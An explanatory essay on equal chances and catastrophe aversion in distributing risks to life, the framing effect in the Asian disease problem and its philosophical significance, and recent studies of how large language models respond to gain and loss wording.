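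Adams also objects that the lottery can fail to treat people as equals. A rescuer sees one person on a rock and two on another, and has time to reach only one rock. He draws lots with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, and the single person wins. On his way there, he notices a third person on the other rock, so he draws again with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and the group of three wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock, which makes two against four. His first lottery had the right odds for those numbers, and the person on the rock with fewer people won it. If proportional chances are what matter, he must now turn back. Adding one person to each rock has reversed his duty, although the two newcomers matter equally.

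The rescuer could avoid this by drawing again whenever he discovers somebody, as Jens Timmermann's version of the lottery requires. In that version, each person gets one ticket, and the rescuer saves the winner and everyone else in the winner's group. David again has a 1/6 chance, but a rescuer who overlooked someone must hold a new draw, because that person had no ticket. Adams's objection therefore applies only to lotteries that give chances to groups. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that the whole debate poses a false choice, since someone can think both that numbers matter and that equal chances have value.

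### One certain death or a small risk for everyone

Decision analysts have usually tested whether people want equality by using options with the same expected number of deaths. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) found that most people preferred the certain death of one person, not yet identified, in a group of 100 to an independent 1 percent risk of death for each member. Their technical note has the same title as Ralph Keeney's earlier paper, *Equity and Public Risk*.

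Both prospects have one expected death. With independent risks, the chance is about 37 percent that nobody dies, 37 percent that one person dies, and 26 percent that two or more die. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents accepted the certain death. Hammerton and colleagues took their result as a sign that most people are catastrophe averse and care less about spreading risk equally.

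Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the comparison in *Equity in Social Risk*, and 42 of 53 respondents (79 percent) preferred the independent risks, compared with 15 percent in the original study. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

The two groups may have had different ideas of how the person who dies is chosen. If chance picks the victim afterwards, each of the 100 people has a 1 percent risk under either prospect, so a wish for equal chances gives no reason to prefer one. If respondents imagine society sacrificing a particular person, she has a 100 percent risk and everyone else has none, so a wish for equal chances favours the independent risks. Rheinberger and Treich think that people dislike "dooming" an individual. That would explain Keller and Sarin's result, but not why Hammerton's respondents felt this dislike less.

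Keller and Sarin also asked people to act as a public health officer on an island where 100 people, 50 northerners and 50 southerners, could catch a fatal disease. The officer had 3,000 milligrams of serum and could give everyone 30 milligrams, which would leave each person with a 10 percent risk of dying. Or she could give the northerners 60 milligrams each and the southerners none, which would leave them with risks of 5 and 15 percent. Ten people would die on average either way. All but one of the 53 respondents gave everyone the same dose.

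Rheinberger and Treich treat this as evidence of catastrophe acceptance, because the equal dose makes the number of deaths slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference respondents are unlikely to have noticed. The 52 people were almost certainly choosing equality, so their answers are weak evidence of their attitude to many deaths at once.

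Respondents may also have objected to favouring one region over another. If the officer had drawn lots to decide which 50 people got the larger dose, every islander would have had a 10 percent risk before the draw, the same as with equal doses. Respondents who still chose equal doses would have cared about something other than equal chances, such as everyone receiving the same treatment.

### Why equal risks can mean larger disasters

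The small difference in the island problem is an instance of a general result. Keeney proved in 1980 that a preference for spreading independent risks more equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Two people are enough to show why. Suppose their risks of dying are p and q, with p the larger, so the chance that both die is pq. If an official moves a small amount of risk, d, from the person in greater danger to the other, the chance that both die becomes

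(p − d)(q + d) = pq + d(p − q − d).

The last term is positive as long as d is smaller than the gap between the two risks. For example, if the risks are 50 and 25 percent, the chance that both people die is 12.5 percent. Equalizing the risks at 37.5 percent raises that chance to about 14.1 percent. The expected number of deaths is unchanged, so the chance that nobody dies rises by the same amount, from 37.5 to about 39.1 percent, and exactly one death becomes less likely. Someone who always prefers more equal risks must therefore accept a wider spread of possible death tolls.

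Keeney's definition depended only on how many people die, and John Broome objected that this misses part of what people mean by fairness. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1983) illustrates the problem with four ways of endangering two people, here called Ann and Ben. Each way has one expected death.

| What happens | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss kills both or neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
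| Each has a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin toss decides which of them dies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ann dies | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under Keeney's definition, tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben dies is no better than letting Ann die, because one person dies either way. Sarin expects most people to find the toss fairer, so he measures two kinds of equality. One compares people's risks beforehand, and by that measure the three options with a coin toss are equally good. The other compares what happens to people in the end, and by that measure the toss that kills both or neither is best, since Ann and Ben share a fate. People who care most about shared fates will prefer that toss, while those who care most about avoiding two deaths will prefer the toss that kills exactly one. In Keller and Sarin's experiments, both kinds of equality affected what people judged fair. Keeney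 and Robert Winkler later included both, along with the number of deaths, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*.

Preferring the toss to Ann's certain death also conflicts with expected utility theory, as the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967. Under the theory, an official who is indifferent between Ann dying and Ben dying should also be indifferent between either death and a coin toss that decides between them. An official who prefers the toss because it is fairer breaks that rule, unless she counts the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

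Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that the conflict can disappear if they are not. In their example, two people start with independent risks of 50 and 25 percent. An official equalizes the risks at 37.5 percent, but arranges them so that the two never die together. There is now a 75 percent chance of one death and no chance of two. If she instead arranges them so that the two either both live or both die, the chance that both die rises to 37.5 percent. For any two people whose individual risks stay the same, the death toll becomes more catastrophic exactly when their deaths become more correlated.

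Rheinberger and Treich quote a stronger claim by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, that society can achieve only one of three goals: the fewest deaths, equal risks or no catastrophes. The coin toss between Ann and Ben is a counterexample, since it shares the risk equally and rules out a double death without increasing expected deaths. But this works only when somebody controls who is exposed, as a hospital does when it draws lots for a drug. Lots cannot decide which neighbours of a chemical plant are exposed to a gas leak.

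### How many lives will people give up for equality?

In the island problem, choosing equality did not mean saving fewer lives. In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints* (1996), Peter Ubel, Michael DeKay and colleagues posed a choice in which it meant saving 100 fewer. They asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer on a fixed budget. A cheap test for the whole population would save 1,000 lives, while a more effective test, which the budget could provide to only half the population, would save 1,100. Of 568 prospective jurors, 56 percent chose the less effective test for everyone, as did 53 percent of 74 medical ethicists and 41 percent of 73 experts in medical decision making.

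Most respondents who chose the cheap test gave fairness as their reason. Others thought that offering a test to half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it. Equal chances alone do not favour the cheap test, because drawing lots for the better test would give everyone the same chance of getting it and a higher chance of being saved. Many respondents therefore seem to have wanted everyone to receive the same care, even if about 9 percent fewer lives were saved. Using Taurek's coin would reduce the expected number of survivors by 40 percent, and using the weighted lottery would reduce it by 13 percent, so the study does not show that people would accept either.

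In a survey about environmental hazards, Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016, *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*) asked people to compare more and less equal distributions of health risks. The average respondent would accept a 22 percent higher average risk if everyone faced the same risk, and people minded inequality in health risks more than inequality in income. The 22 percent is higher than the 9 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because the 22 percent is a percentage of the risk, not of the lives that a programme saves.

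Equal chances also matter to people when experimenters pay out real money. In several experiments that Rheinberger and Treich review, participants divided a risky sum between themselves and someone else, and a significant share preferred to equalize the chances. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, found that most of their subjects cared about fair chances and also adjusted their risk-taking to avoid unequal outcomes. A person's attitude to risk for herself therefore poorly predicts the risks she will take when others are affected.

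People who want equal chances may still consider lotteries unfair. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (2016), Pius Krütli and colleagues asked 1,267 people, including lay people and general practitioners, to rate how fair different rules were for allocating donor organs, hospital beds in an epidemic and joint replacements. About 84 percent of lay people considered it fair to give organs to the sickest patients first. Lay people and general practitioners both rated a lottery as very unfair.

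Dominic Wilkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Which Factors Should Be Included in Triage?*, asked 763 people in Britain which of two patients should get the only ventilator, with a coin toss as a third option. When the patients differed in their chance of survival, between 72 and 93 percent chose the one more likely to live, depending on the size of the difference. More people chose the coin toss when the difference was small.

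Taurek's six patients differ only in how much of the drug they need, so these surveys are only weak evidence against his view. They show that the public treats a coin toss as a way to settle close cases. Someone who gives a ventilator to a patient with a 70 percent chance of survival instead of one with a 30 percent chance is choosing more expected survivors over equal chances.

### Equal chances in the disease problem

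In the disease problem, one programme will save 200 people, but respondents don't know which 200. A respondent may imagine that these are the people who live near a hospital or have a milder form of the illness. Those 200 would be certain to survive and the other 400 certain to die, while the gamble would give all 600 a one-in-three chance of survival. A respondent who wants equal chances would choose the gamble even if she valued every life equally and took the probabilities at face value, and the experimenter would record her as risk seeking.

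Yeo points out that several reasons for gambling apply only if the sure option's survivors are already settled, for instance because 45 people are stuck in one container and five in another. Someone may think that everyone should have at least some chance, that chances should be as equal as possible, or that luck should decide who lives. None of these reasons favours the gamble if a lottery picks the survivors, as it did on Yeo's island. An experimenter could therefore separate a preference for equal chances from risk attitudes by testing both versions of the sure option.

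| Option | Each person's chance of survival | Number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Save 200 people already identified | certain for 200, none for 400 | 200 |
| Save 200 people drawn by lottery | one in three | 200 |
| Gamble | one in three | 600 or nobody |

One sure option saves 200 people who are already identified, and the other saves 200 people picked by lottery. Since both save the same number, a choice between them shows only whether a person cares about equal chances. The lottery and the gamble give everyone the same chance, so a choice between them shows a person's attitude to risk without that concern. If 60 percent of respondents gambled when the 200 were already identified, and 45 percent of a similar group gambled when a lottery picked them, the wish for equal chances would account for 15 percentage points of the gambling in the first group.

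A preference for equal chances does not easily explain the framing effect. The gamble gives everyone the same chance whether the questionnaire mentions survivors or deaths, so this preference should raise the share of gamblers in both frames and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap would widen only if "400 people will die" made respondents think of particular victims more than "200 people will be saved" does. Telling both groups that a lottery will choose which 200 people survive under the sure option would test this.

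Even with the lottery, some people might choose the gamble because they want all 600 to share the same fate. Researchers cannot distinguish this from risk seeking using choices about numbers alone, because when everyone's chance of survival is the same in both options, the option that makes people more likely to live or die together also has the more variable death toll.

An experimenter could still learn something by adding a drug that has a one-in-three chance of working in each patient, independently of the others. It would almost always save between about 175 and 225 of the 600, so the total would be nearly as predictable as with the lottery for 200 places, and nobody would have to choose who lives. If people preferred this drug to the lottery, they would be objecting to the draw itself.

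## Are frame-dependent judgments about lives mistakes?

Someone who wants to give all 600 people the same chance has a reason to gamble in both frames. Choosing the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other is harder to defend. If saving 200 people for certain is a good reason to take the sure option in one frame, it is an equally good reason in the other, where the sure option also saves 200.

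### The rule that descriptions should not matter

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman held that rational preferences should not reverse when only the frame changes. They stated this rule more fully in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) and called it invariance. Under this rule, a person who would accept, on reflection, that two descriptions are of the same problem should choose the same way under both, even if she never reflects.

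Under this definition, the chooser judges whether two descriptions match. Many of Mandel's respondents read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and someone who reads it that way can choose differently in the two versions without breaking the rule. Choosing differently is an error for people who take both versions to mean exactly 200 survivors and 400 deaths.

Invariance is a weaker requirement than expected utility theory, which also requires cancellation, the rule that a choice should not depend on outcomes that are the same under every option. Many theorists have rejected cancellation, but Yaari and most others who proposed alternatives kept invariance. Buchak's Bob, who is cautious about gambles but counts every life equally, takes the sure option in both frames because he considers only how many people end up alive. So a person can be cautious or bold about lives and still satisfy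 invariance, as long as she does not choose the sure option when it is described as 200 people saved and the gamble when the sure option is described as 400 people dying.

Breaking the rule can leave people worse off, as Tversky and Kahneman showed with a pair of money choices. Of the students they tested, 73 percent took the sure gain of $240 and also gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When another 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them picked the better pair. If the stakes were lives instead of dollars, an agency that followed the majority in both choices would end up with ten fewer survivors at the same odds.

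The disease problem involves no such loss, because the sure option and the gamble save the same number of people on average. The only argument against people who switch when the wording changes is that their choices violate invariance.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to choose by expected numbers, which they thought had some appeal for human lives but not for money. The other is to translate every problem into a standard description before choosing, but they saw no obvious standard, since a planner could count deaths from the disease in question, from all diseases or from all causes.

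A planner's choice between the programmes can depend on the standard she uses to evaluate them. Suppose her value function flattens as deaths increase. If she counts only deaths from the outbreak, she will gamble. If she counts all deaths in a country where two million people die every year anyway, her value function is almost perfectly straight between 2,000,000 and 2,000,600 deaths, so she is practically indifferent between the programmes. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, points out that the programmes look identical if one considers a single person instead of the total, since each gives that person a one-in-three chance of living. Invariance rules out switching between standards, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

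### Reasons that a description can bring out

In *Rational framing effects*, the philosopher Bermúdez (2022) argues that frame-dependent preferences are not always irrational. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who can get wind for his fleet only by sacrificing his daughter to a goddess. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail his ships and people than murder his daughter, yet he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out real reasons that the other hides, and that a person who takes a complicated situation seriously may be right to respond to both.

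Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the disease problem. He thinks that people in such experiments usually fail to notice that the options are the same. One could extend it by arguing that "400 people will die" draws attention to the people the sure option gives up on, while "200 people will be saved" draws attention to those the gamble would put at risk. Both concerns are reasonable, but they justify feeling torn, and a respondent who has both in mind has no reason to let the wording of the question decide the choice.

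People who have no preference between the programmes have a simpler defence. Many of Yeo's participants thought that the captain could permissibly choose either rescue, and someone with that view breaks no rule by letting the wording decide. Indifference probably explains some of the switching, but if it explained all of it, the wording should stop mattering once one programme saves more people on average. DeKay and colleagues found that it still mattered, although it made no significant difference in the two of Peters and Levin's problems where the gamble was better on average.

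The philosophers Sandra Dreisbach and Daniel Guevara argue that a single moral outlook can support both majority choices. According to *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), a blog post about their paper, "400 people will die" can suggest that the programme itself kills them, so the choice seems to be between a certain harm and a risk of harm. "200 people will be saved" suggests a choice between a certain benefit and a chance of one. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so they could refuse to cause 400 certain deaths and still prefer a certain rescue to a risky one.

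In her doctoral dissertation, *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, Dreisbach (2012) had already described stories that fit the two versions. The problem mentions programmes to "combat the disease" without explaining how they work. A reader of the gain frame may imagine a choice between two vaccines, one proven but with doses for only 200 people, the other experimental but plentiful. Choosing the experimental vaccine puts at risk 200 people who could have been safe, which Dreisbach considers close to harming them. A reader of the loss frame may instead imagine 600 people who are already ill, and a choice between a treatment that works for some of them and an experimental one that works for all or none, a kind of gamble that terminally ill patients sometimes take.

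The blogger objected that people would surely still gamble if the question were worded to say that 400 people "will die of the disease". A commenter replied that a programme whose adoption leads to 400 deaths from a disease still sounds like the cause of those deaths. Both relied on their own sense of the wording, without data.

Other experiments give better reason to doubt that moral views explain most of the effect. Peters and Levin found about as large a gap for a bad stock investment, which involves no killing, as for a disease. Kühberger also reviews experiments with animals. In one, 14 starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven, and then chose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Starlings, apes, capuchin monkeys and rats all took risks in a way that resembled people's choices about gains and losses. Moral views may still explain some people's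 answers, but it would be a coincidence if they produced the same pattern as a bias that also affects choices about money and food.

### Does framing discredit moral intuitions?

Dreisbach was replying to the philosopher Tamara Horowitz, who in 1998 used the disease problem to attack the doctrine of doing and allowing, the principle that causing a harm is harder to justify than allowing one. In one of Foot's cases, a rescuer can save five people from drowning or one person elsewhere. In another, he can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Warren Quinn, who defended the doctrine, judged that the rescuer should save the five in the first case but must not drive over the man in the second.

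Horowitz thought that prospect theory could explain these judgments without the doctrine. On her account, the baseline people use tends to depend on the wording: the person is dead in the baseline for "fail to save" and alive in the baseline for "kill". Killing him then counts as a loss and failing to save him as only a missed gain, and people give losses more weight. She argued that if the judgments arise this way, they are not moral intuitions, and Quinn cannot use them as evidence for a moral principle.

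The analogy is weak because the disease problem describes the same outcomes in two ways, while Foot's cases contain two different acts. A difference in people's responses is a framing effect only if the acts are alike in every way that matters, and whether killing is like failing to save is the question in dispute. Frances Kamm insisted in her reply to Horowitz that such comparisons need essentially identical cases. She also separated the distinction between losses and missed gains from the distinction between harming and not helping. For example, a bystander who ignores a theft lets the owner suffer a loss but does not cause it. In a 1999 reply, Mark van Roojen questioned whether a psychological explanation of a moral judgment is enough to undermine it.

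Horowitz's calculation, as Dreisbach reconstructs it, has a further problem. With one person alive as the reference point, driving over the man to reach the five counts as a gain of three lives, and refusing counts as a loss of four. Prospect theory therefore ranks driving over him above refusing, contrary to Quinn's judgment. Horowitz claimed only that the gap between the options is wider in the first case, which makes the reason to save the five seem more compelling there. That might explain why people hesitate in the second case, but not why they think the killing is wrong.

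A more direct test changes the words and keeps the act the same. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill found in 1996 that more people agreed to act when the question was worded in terms of saving than in terms of killing.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses results like this to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any argument. He argues that if two descriptions are morally equivalent and people judge them differently, at least one judgment must be wrong. If this happens often enough, the process that produces the judgments is unreliable, and nobody should trust its results without independent support. He does not conclude that all moral judgments are unjustified, so a defender of Quinn's doctrine could still argue for it on other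 grounds.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people saw each version, the framing effect was d = 0.50, or about 24 percentage points. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing, a sign of publication bias. After McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimates of that kind, using a method called trim-and-fill, the effect fell to d = 0.22, or about 11 points.

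The lower figure is probably too low for the disease problem itself. The Many Labs project reported every result and found d = 0.60. Trim-and-fill assumes that missing studies cause lopsided results, but real differences between experiments can also cause them, and those differences were large here.

Neither figure is much evidence about moral intuitions in general. Of the 243 estimates, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from altered versions of it, and only 36 from everything else, including trolley cases. The disease problem also asks people which programme they favour, and McDonald and colleagues meant to exclude studies that asked for preferences instead of moral judgments. A strict reading of their criteria would therefore remove most of their data.

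Even taken at face value, the gaps give an error rate only under certain assumptions. Suppose that the descriptions are equivalent, that only one programme is right, and that wording pushes people in only one direction. A 24-point gap then means that 24 people in 100 change their answer with the description. Each is wrong under one description, so the wording causes about 12 wrong answers per 100. For the lower figure, it causes five or six. If some people switch in the opposite direction, there are more errors, because opposite switches cancel out in the averages. If both programmes are permissible, there may be no errors.

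An error rate of 6 or 12 percent may be tolerable in casual conversation but not in decisions about who lives. McDonald and colleagues accept that the tolerable rate depends on the stakes and that psychological research cannot determine it. The calculation also doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it gives no reason to trust the gain frame over the loss frame.

### What people do when they see both versions

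Since invariance depends on what people would accept on reflection, one way to test it is to show them both versions. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that respondents who learned that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted to take the sure option when the question was about lives saved and to gamble when it was about lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared the effect to an optical illusion, which persists even after people know about it. They did not report how many people reacted this way.

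Bermúdez reports nearly the opposite, that people usually revise their answers when someone points out the framing effect. He cites a 1999 study by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein in which presenting both frames together reduced the bias. The two accounts may describe different things, since a person can change her answer and still feel the pull of each description.

In nineteen of the articles that McDonald and colleagues collected, the same people answered both versions, and the effect was still present (d = 0.67). Answering both versions is therefore not enough to make people's choices consistent, though some participants may never have noticed that the questions matched. The 0.67 is on a different scale from the 0.50, so it does not mean that people are more inconsistent when they see both versions.

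Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people were more consistent when they considered two moral dilemmas at the same time. But consistency alone does not show that someone has corrected a mistake. A respondent who takes the sure option in the gain frame may choose it again in the loss frame just to avoid contradicting herself, and she might have gambled both times if she had seen the loss frame first.

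Experiments that made people think harder or gave them fuller information are more informative. The framing effect disappeared when Takemura's respondents had to justify their choices in writing, and it fell to 10 points when DeKay's respondents read complete descriptions. Both results suggest that much of the effect is a mistake by people's own standards. But fuller information did not lead everyone to the same programme. When both outcomes were stated, most of Druckman's respondents chose the gamble, while most of Gaines's chose the sure option.

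### Looking for the preference behind the choices

Economists who evaluate policies usually want to respect people's preferences, but choices that change with the frame do not reveal a single preference. One proposal, made in 2001 by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker, is to ask people the usual questions about gambles and then correct the answers for bias, using prospect theory's average estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion. Policymakers would use the corrected values in an expected utility calculation.

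For example, a researcher asks what chance of saving all 600 people would be as good as saving 200 for certain, and the respondent answers 50 percent. Without correction, this means that saving 200 is worth 50 percent as much as saving 600. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that people treat a 50 percent chance of a gain as if it were about 42 percent, so the corrected figure is about 42 percent.

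That correction assumes that she counts from nobody being saved. If she counts from the 200 certain survivors, the gamble offers a chance to gain 400 more and a risk of losing the 200. Write u for the value of saving 200 as a fraction of the value of saving 600. With losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains, and a 50 percent chance of a loss weighted at about 0.45, her answer means that

0.42 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.45 × u,

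which makes u about 0.29. If she valued every life equally, u would be one third. The same answer therefore implies that further lives add less value under one correction and more value under the other. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found that their corrections removed the discrepancy between two standard ways of measuring utility, which is some evidence for them. But the right correction depends on where a person starts counting, and that is what the wording of the disease problem changes.

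The philosopher Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist*, objects to this kind of correction even if expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory describes people accurately. She doubts that the corrected function measures what its users intend, and she objects that the method imposes risk neutrality. For example, once an economist replaces Bob's weights with plain probabilities, Bob counts as indifferent between the programmes. If Bob would defend his caution after thinking about it, the economist has overruled him while claiming to serve his goals.

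Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck instead rely on people whose choices do not depend on the frame. They assume that nobody would take the sure option in the loss frame but gamble in the gain frame. Everyone who takes the sure option in the loss frame would then take it in both frames, and everyone who gambles in the gain frame would gamble in both. In the 1981 data, these groups are 22 and 28 percent of the students. Together they make up half of the students, and 44 percent of that half prefer the sure option. The table applies the same calculation to other results, in percentages.

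| Experiment | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Consistent choosers | Sure option among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1981 | 72 | 22 | 50 | 44 |
| Meta-analysis of 1999 | 63 | 41 | 78 | 53 |
| Druckman, 2001 | 68 | 23 | 55 | 42 |
| Gaines, 2020 | 57 | 52 | 95 | 55 |

The method does not depend on prospect theory, but it leaves out everyone whose choice changes with the frame. Goldin and Reck note that working out the whole population's preferences requires evidence on how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. Without it, the 1981 data show only that between 22 and 72 percent of the students preferred the sure option.

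Two of the experiments allow a rough check of the method because they included a group that read about both survivors and deaths. In Druckman's, 43 percent of that group took the sure option, almost the same as the 42 percent of consistent choosers who did. In Gaines's, 66 percent took it, but the method implies a share between 52 and 57 percent. With about 330 people in each group, chance would seldom produce a difference that large. Either the frame moved some of Gaines's respondents in the unexpected direction, or reading both outcomes influenced their choices rather than just revealing a preference they already had.

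Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in 2016. They argued that economists who correct people's choices picture each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's behavior. Psychologists have no evidence for such an agent. A person who makes no errors of arithmetic or attention could still feel differently about 200 rescues and 400 deaths, and in that case correcting errors would not reveal a single preference. The objection is more serious for Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, who assign everyone a corrected value function, than for Goldin and Reck, who can say that people who switch may have no settled preference.

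The puzzled respondents of 1984 fit this objection well. They had made a mistake, because they had broken a rule they accepted, but they could not tell from rereading the problems which answer to change. Kahneman and Tversky advised testing important preferences by deliberately describing the problem in more than one way. At most half of the students in the 1981 experiment would have chosen the same program under both descriptions.

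## Do language models make the same choices?

Each student in the 1981 experiment saw only one version of the disease problem, so nobody could tell which of them would have switched. Researchers can test both versions on the same language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If they use separate conversations, the model has no record of the first version when it answers the second. A model that takes the sure option when 200 people "are saved" but gambles when 400 "will die" has switched.

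A model's answers can vary randomly, so researchers ask each question repeatedly and count the responses. A result of 70 percent means that one model chose the sure option in 70 percent of its conversations, not that 70 percent of a population prefers it.

### Six models and an outbreak

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested the models on four scenarios that each put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, city equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option saved a third of the units, and the gamble saved all or none. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version. Each model answered each version 30 times under each condition, giving 11,519 choices in total.

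Given only the scenario, all six models chose the sure option less often in the loss frame than in the gain frame. The framing effect ranged from 27 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 26 to 30 points in the largest studies of people. The models chose the sure option 83 to 100 percent of the time in the gain frame, so most of the variation between models came from the loss frame.

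In other runs, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows the framing effect in percentage points. The last column covers only the outbreak scenario, the one about lives, and combines all the runs with cards.

| Model | All scenarios, no cards | All scenarios, up to four cards | Outbreak only, with cards |
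|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 | 33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 | 53 |

With cards, nearly all of GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's remaining sensitivity to wording came from the outbreak scenario. Their framing effects in the other three scenarios were between 0 and 3 points. In the choices about lives, the wording shifted most models' preferences without reversing them. When the sure option meant that 400 people would die, five of the six models still chose it in more than half of the runs, though Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 51 percent. GPT-4o-mini chose it in 44 percent.

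### What the cards changed

Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the smaller effects with cards don't show that reading more makes a model less sensitive to wording. In the outbreak, the gamble would take about two weeks to work and had unknown side effects, while the sure option worked immediately and had mild, well-documented ones. A model that would otherwise gamble because of the word "die" might take the sure option after reading this, even if the word influenced it just as much.

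The cards also restated the outcomes. The worst-case card, which the models opened in most runs, adds that 400 people are not saved under the sure option, which the gain frame leaves out. Similarly complete descriptions reduced the effect to 10 points among DeKay's respondents. Another card describes the sure option's survivors as "a known subgroup of 200 people", which would be a reason to gamble for anyone who wants all 600 to have an equal chance.

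The conversation format also changed, because models answered immediately when there were no cards but otherwise chose cards first and answered in a second turn. Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem, since the format is the same. From two cards to four, the framing effect shrank in four models and grew in two. GPT-4o-mini's effect rose from 36 points to 66, higher than the 60 points it showed without cards.

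Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios and cards to 198 students at Penn State, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When students opened at most one card, they took the sure option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference between the two. Students who open four cards may differ from those who open none, so reading more cards may not be what removed the gap.

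The comparison has a worse problem for choices about lives, because the study has no human framing effect to compare with the models' answers. The students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, described as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, described as losses. No student read about an outbreak in which 400 people would die.

### Do models that reason first resist the wording?

All six models answered directly, without first working through intermediate steps as reasoning models do. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had found that such models were largely insensitive to gains and losses.

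Ge and colleagues gave three pairs of money gambles to 20 models and to 360 Americans. The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much like someone who always wants the highest average payoff. The conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed their choices depending on how the options were framed and ordered. Comparisons between open models from the same family suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference. People's responses to framing and order were closer to those of the reasoning models.

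These results are about money, and their gain and loss versions describe different outcomes. In one pair, the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500, once as winnings and once as losses. The disease problem instead describes the same outcomes in two ways, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths.

The scoring rule makes the comparison with people harder still. Ge and colleagues count a chooser as consistent if she picks an option as a gain about as often as she rejects it as a loss. Someone who goes by averages passes, because she takes the gamble that wins $4,000 on average and accepts the certain loss of $3,500. Someone who takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss, the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found with money, also passes. Someone who always chose the certain amount would fail completely. People's good score is therefore compatible with a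 strong tendency to play safe with gains and gamble on losses.

One option in each pair is also slightly better on average, so a model that multiplies correctly can identify it. In the disease problem the averages are equal, so the arithmetic favors neither option. A reasoning model that calculates this must still pick one if the experimenter accepts only a single letter, and its choice might then depend on the wording.

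*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that framing affected models even when they reasoned before answering. Payne gave five models new scenarios, each with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option that had the same average outcome. Two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and a version of Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned first. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the safe play 89 percent of the time when the teams were level and the riskiest play 86 percent of the time when their own team was behind. In a story about changing careers, all five models were instead more cautious when facing a loss. Framing made little difference in a scenario about a business merger.

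The frame also affected choices in several stories about international crises, but it had no effect when Payne removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics. The size of the effect depended little on whether a model had calculated the average payoffs in its written explanation. Payne concludes that the attitude to risk comes from the language of the scenario.

But Payne's frames also change the facts. A team that is 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to take chances, since losing by 17 is no worse than losing by 15. Some of what he measured may be a sensible response to being behind.

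### Advice about risky decisions

Gain and loss wording also affects the advice that models give to individuals. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone must decide whether to accept a treatment, make an investment, change career or pursue a legal claim. As in the disease problem, the two wordings were equivalent, such as a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

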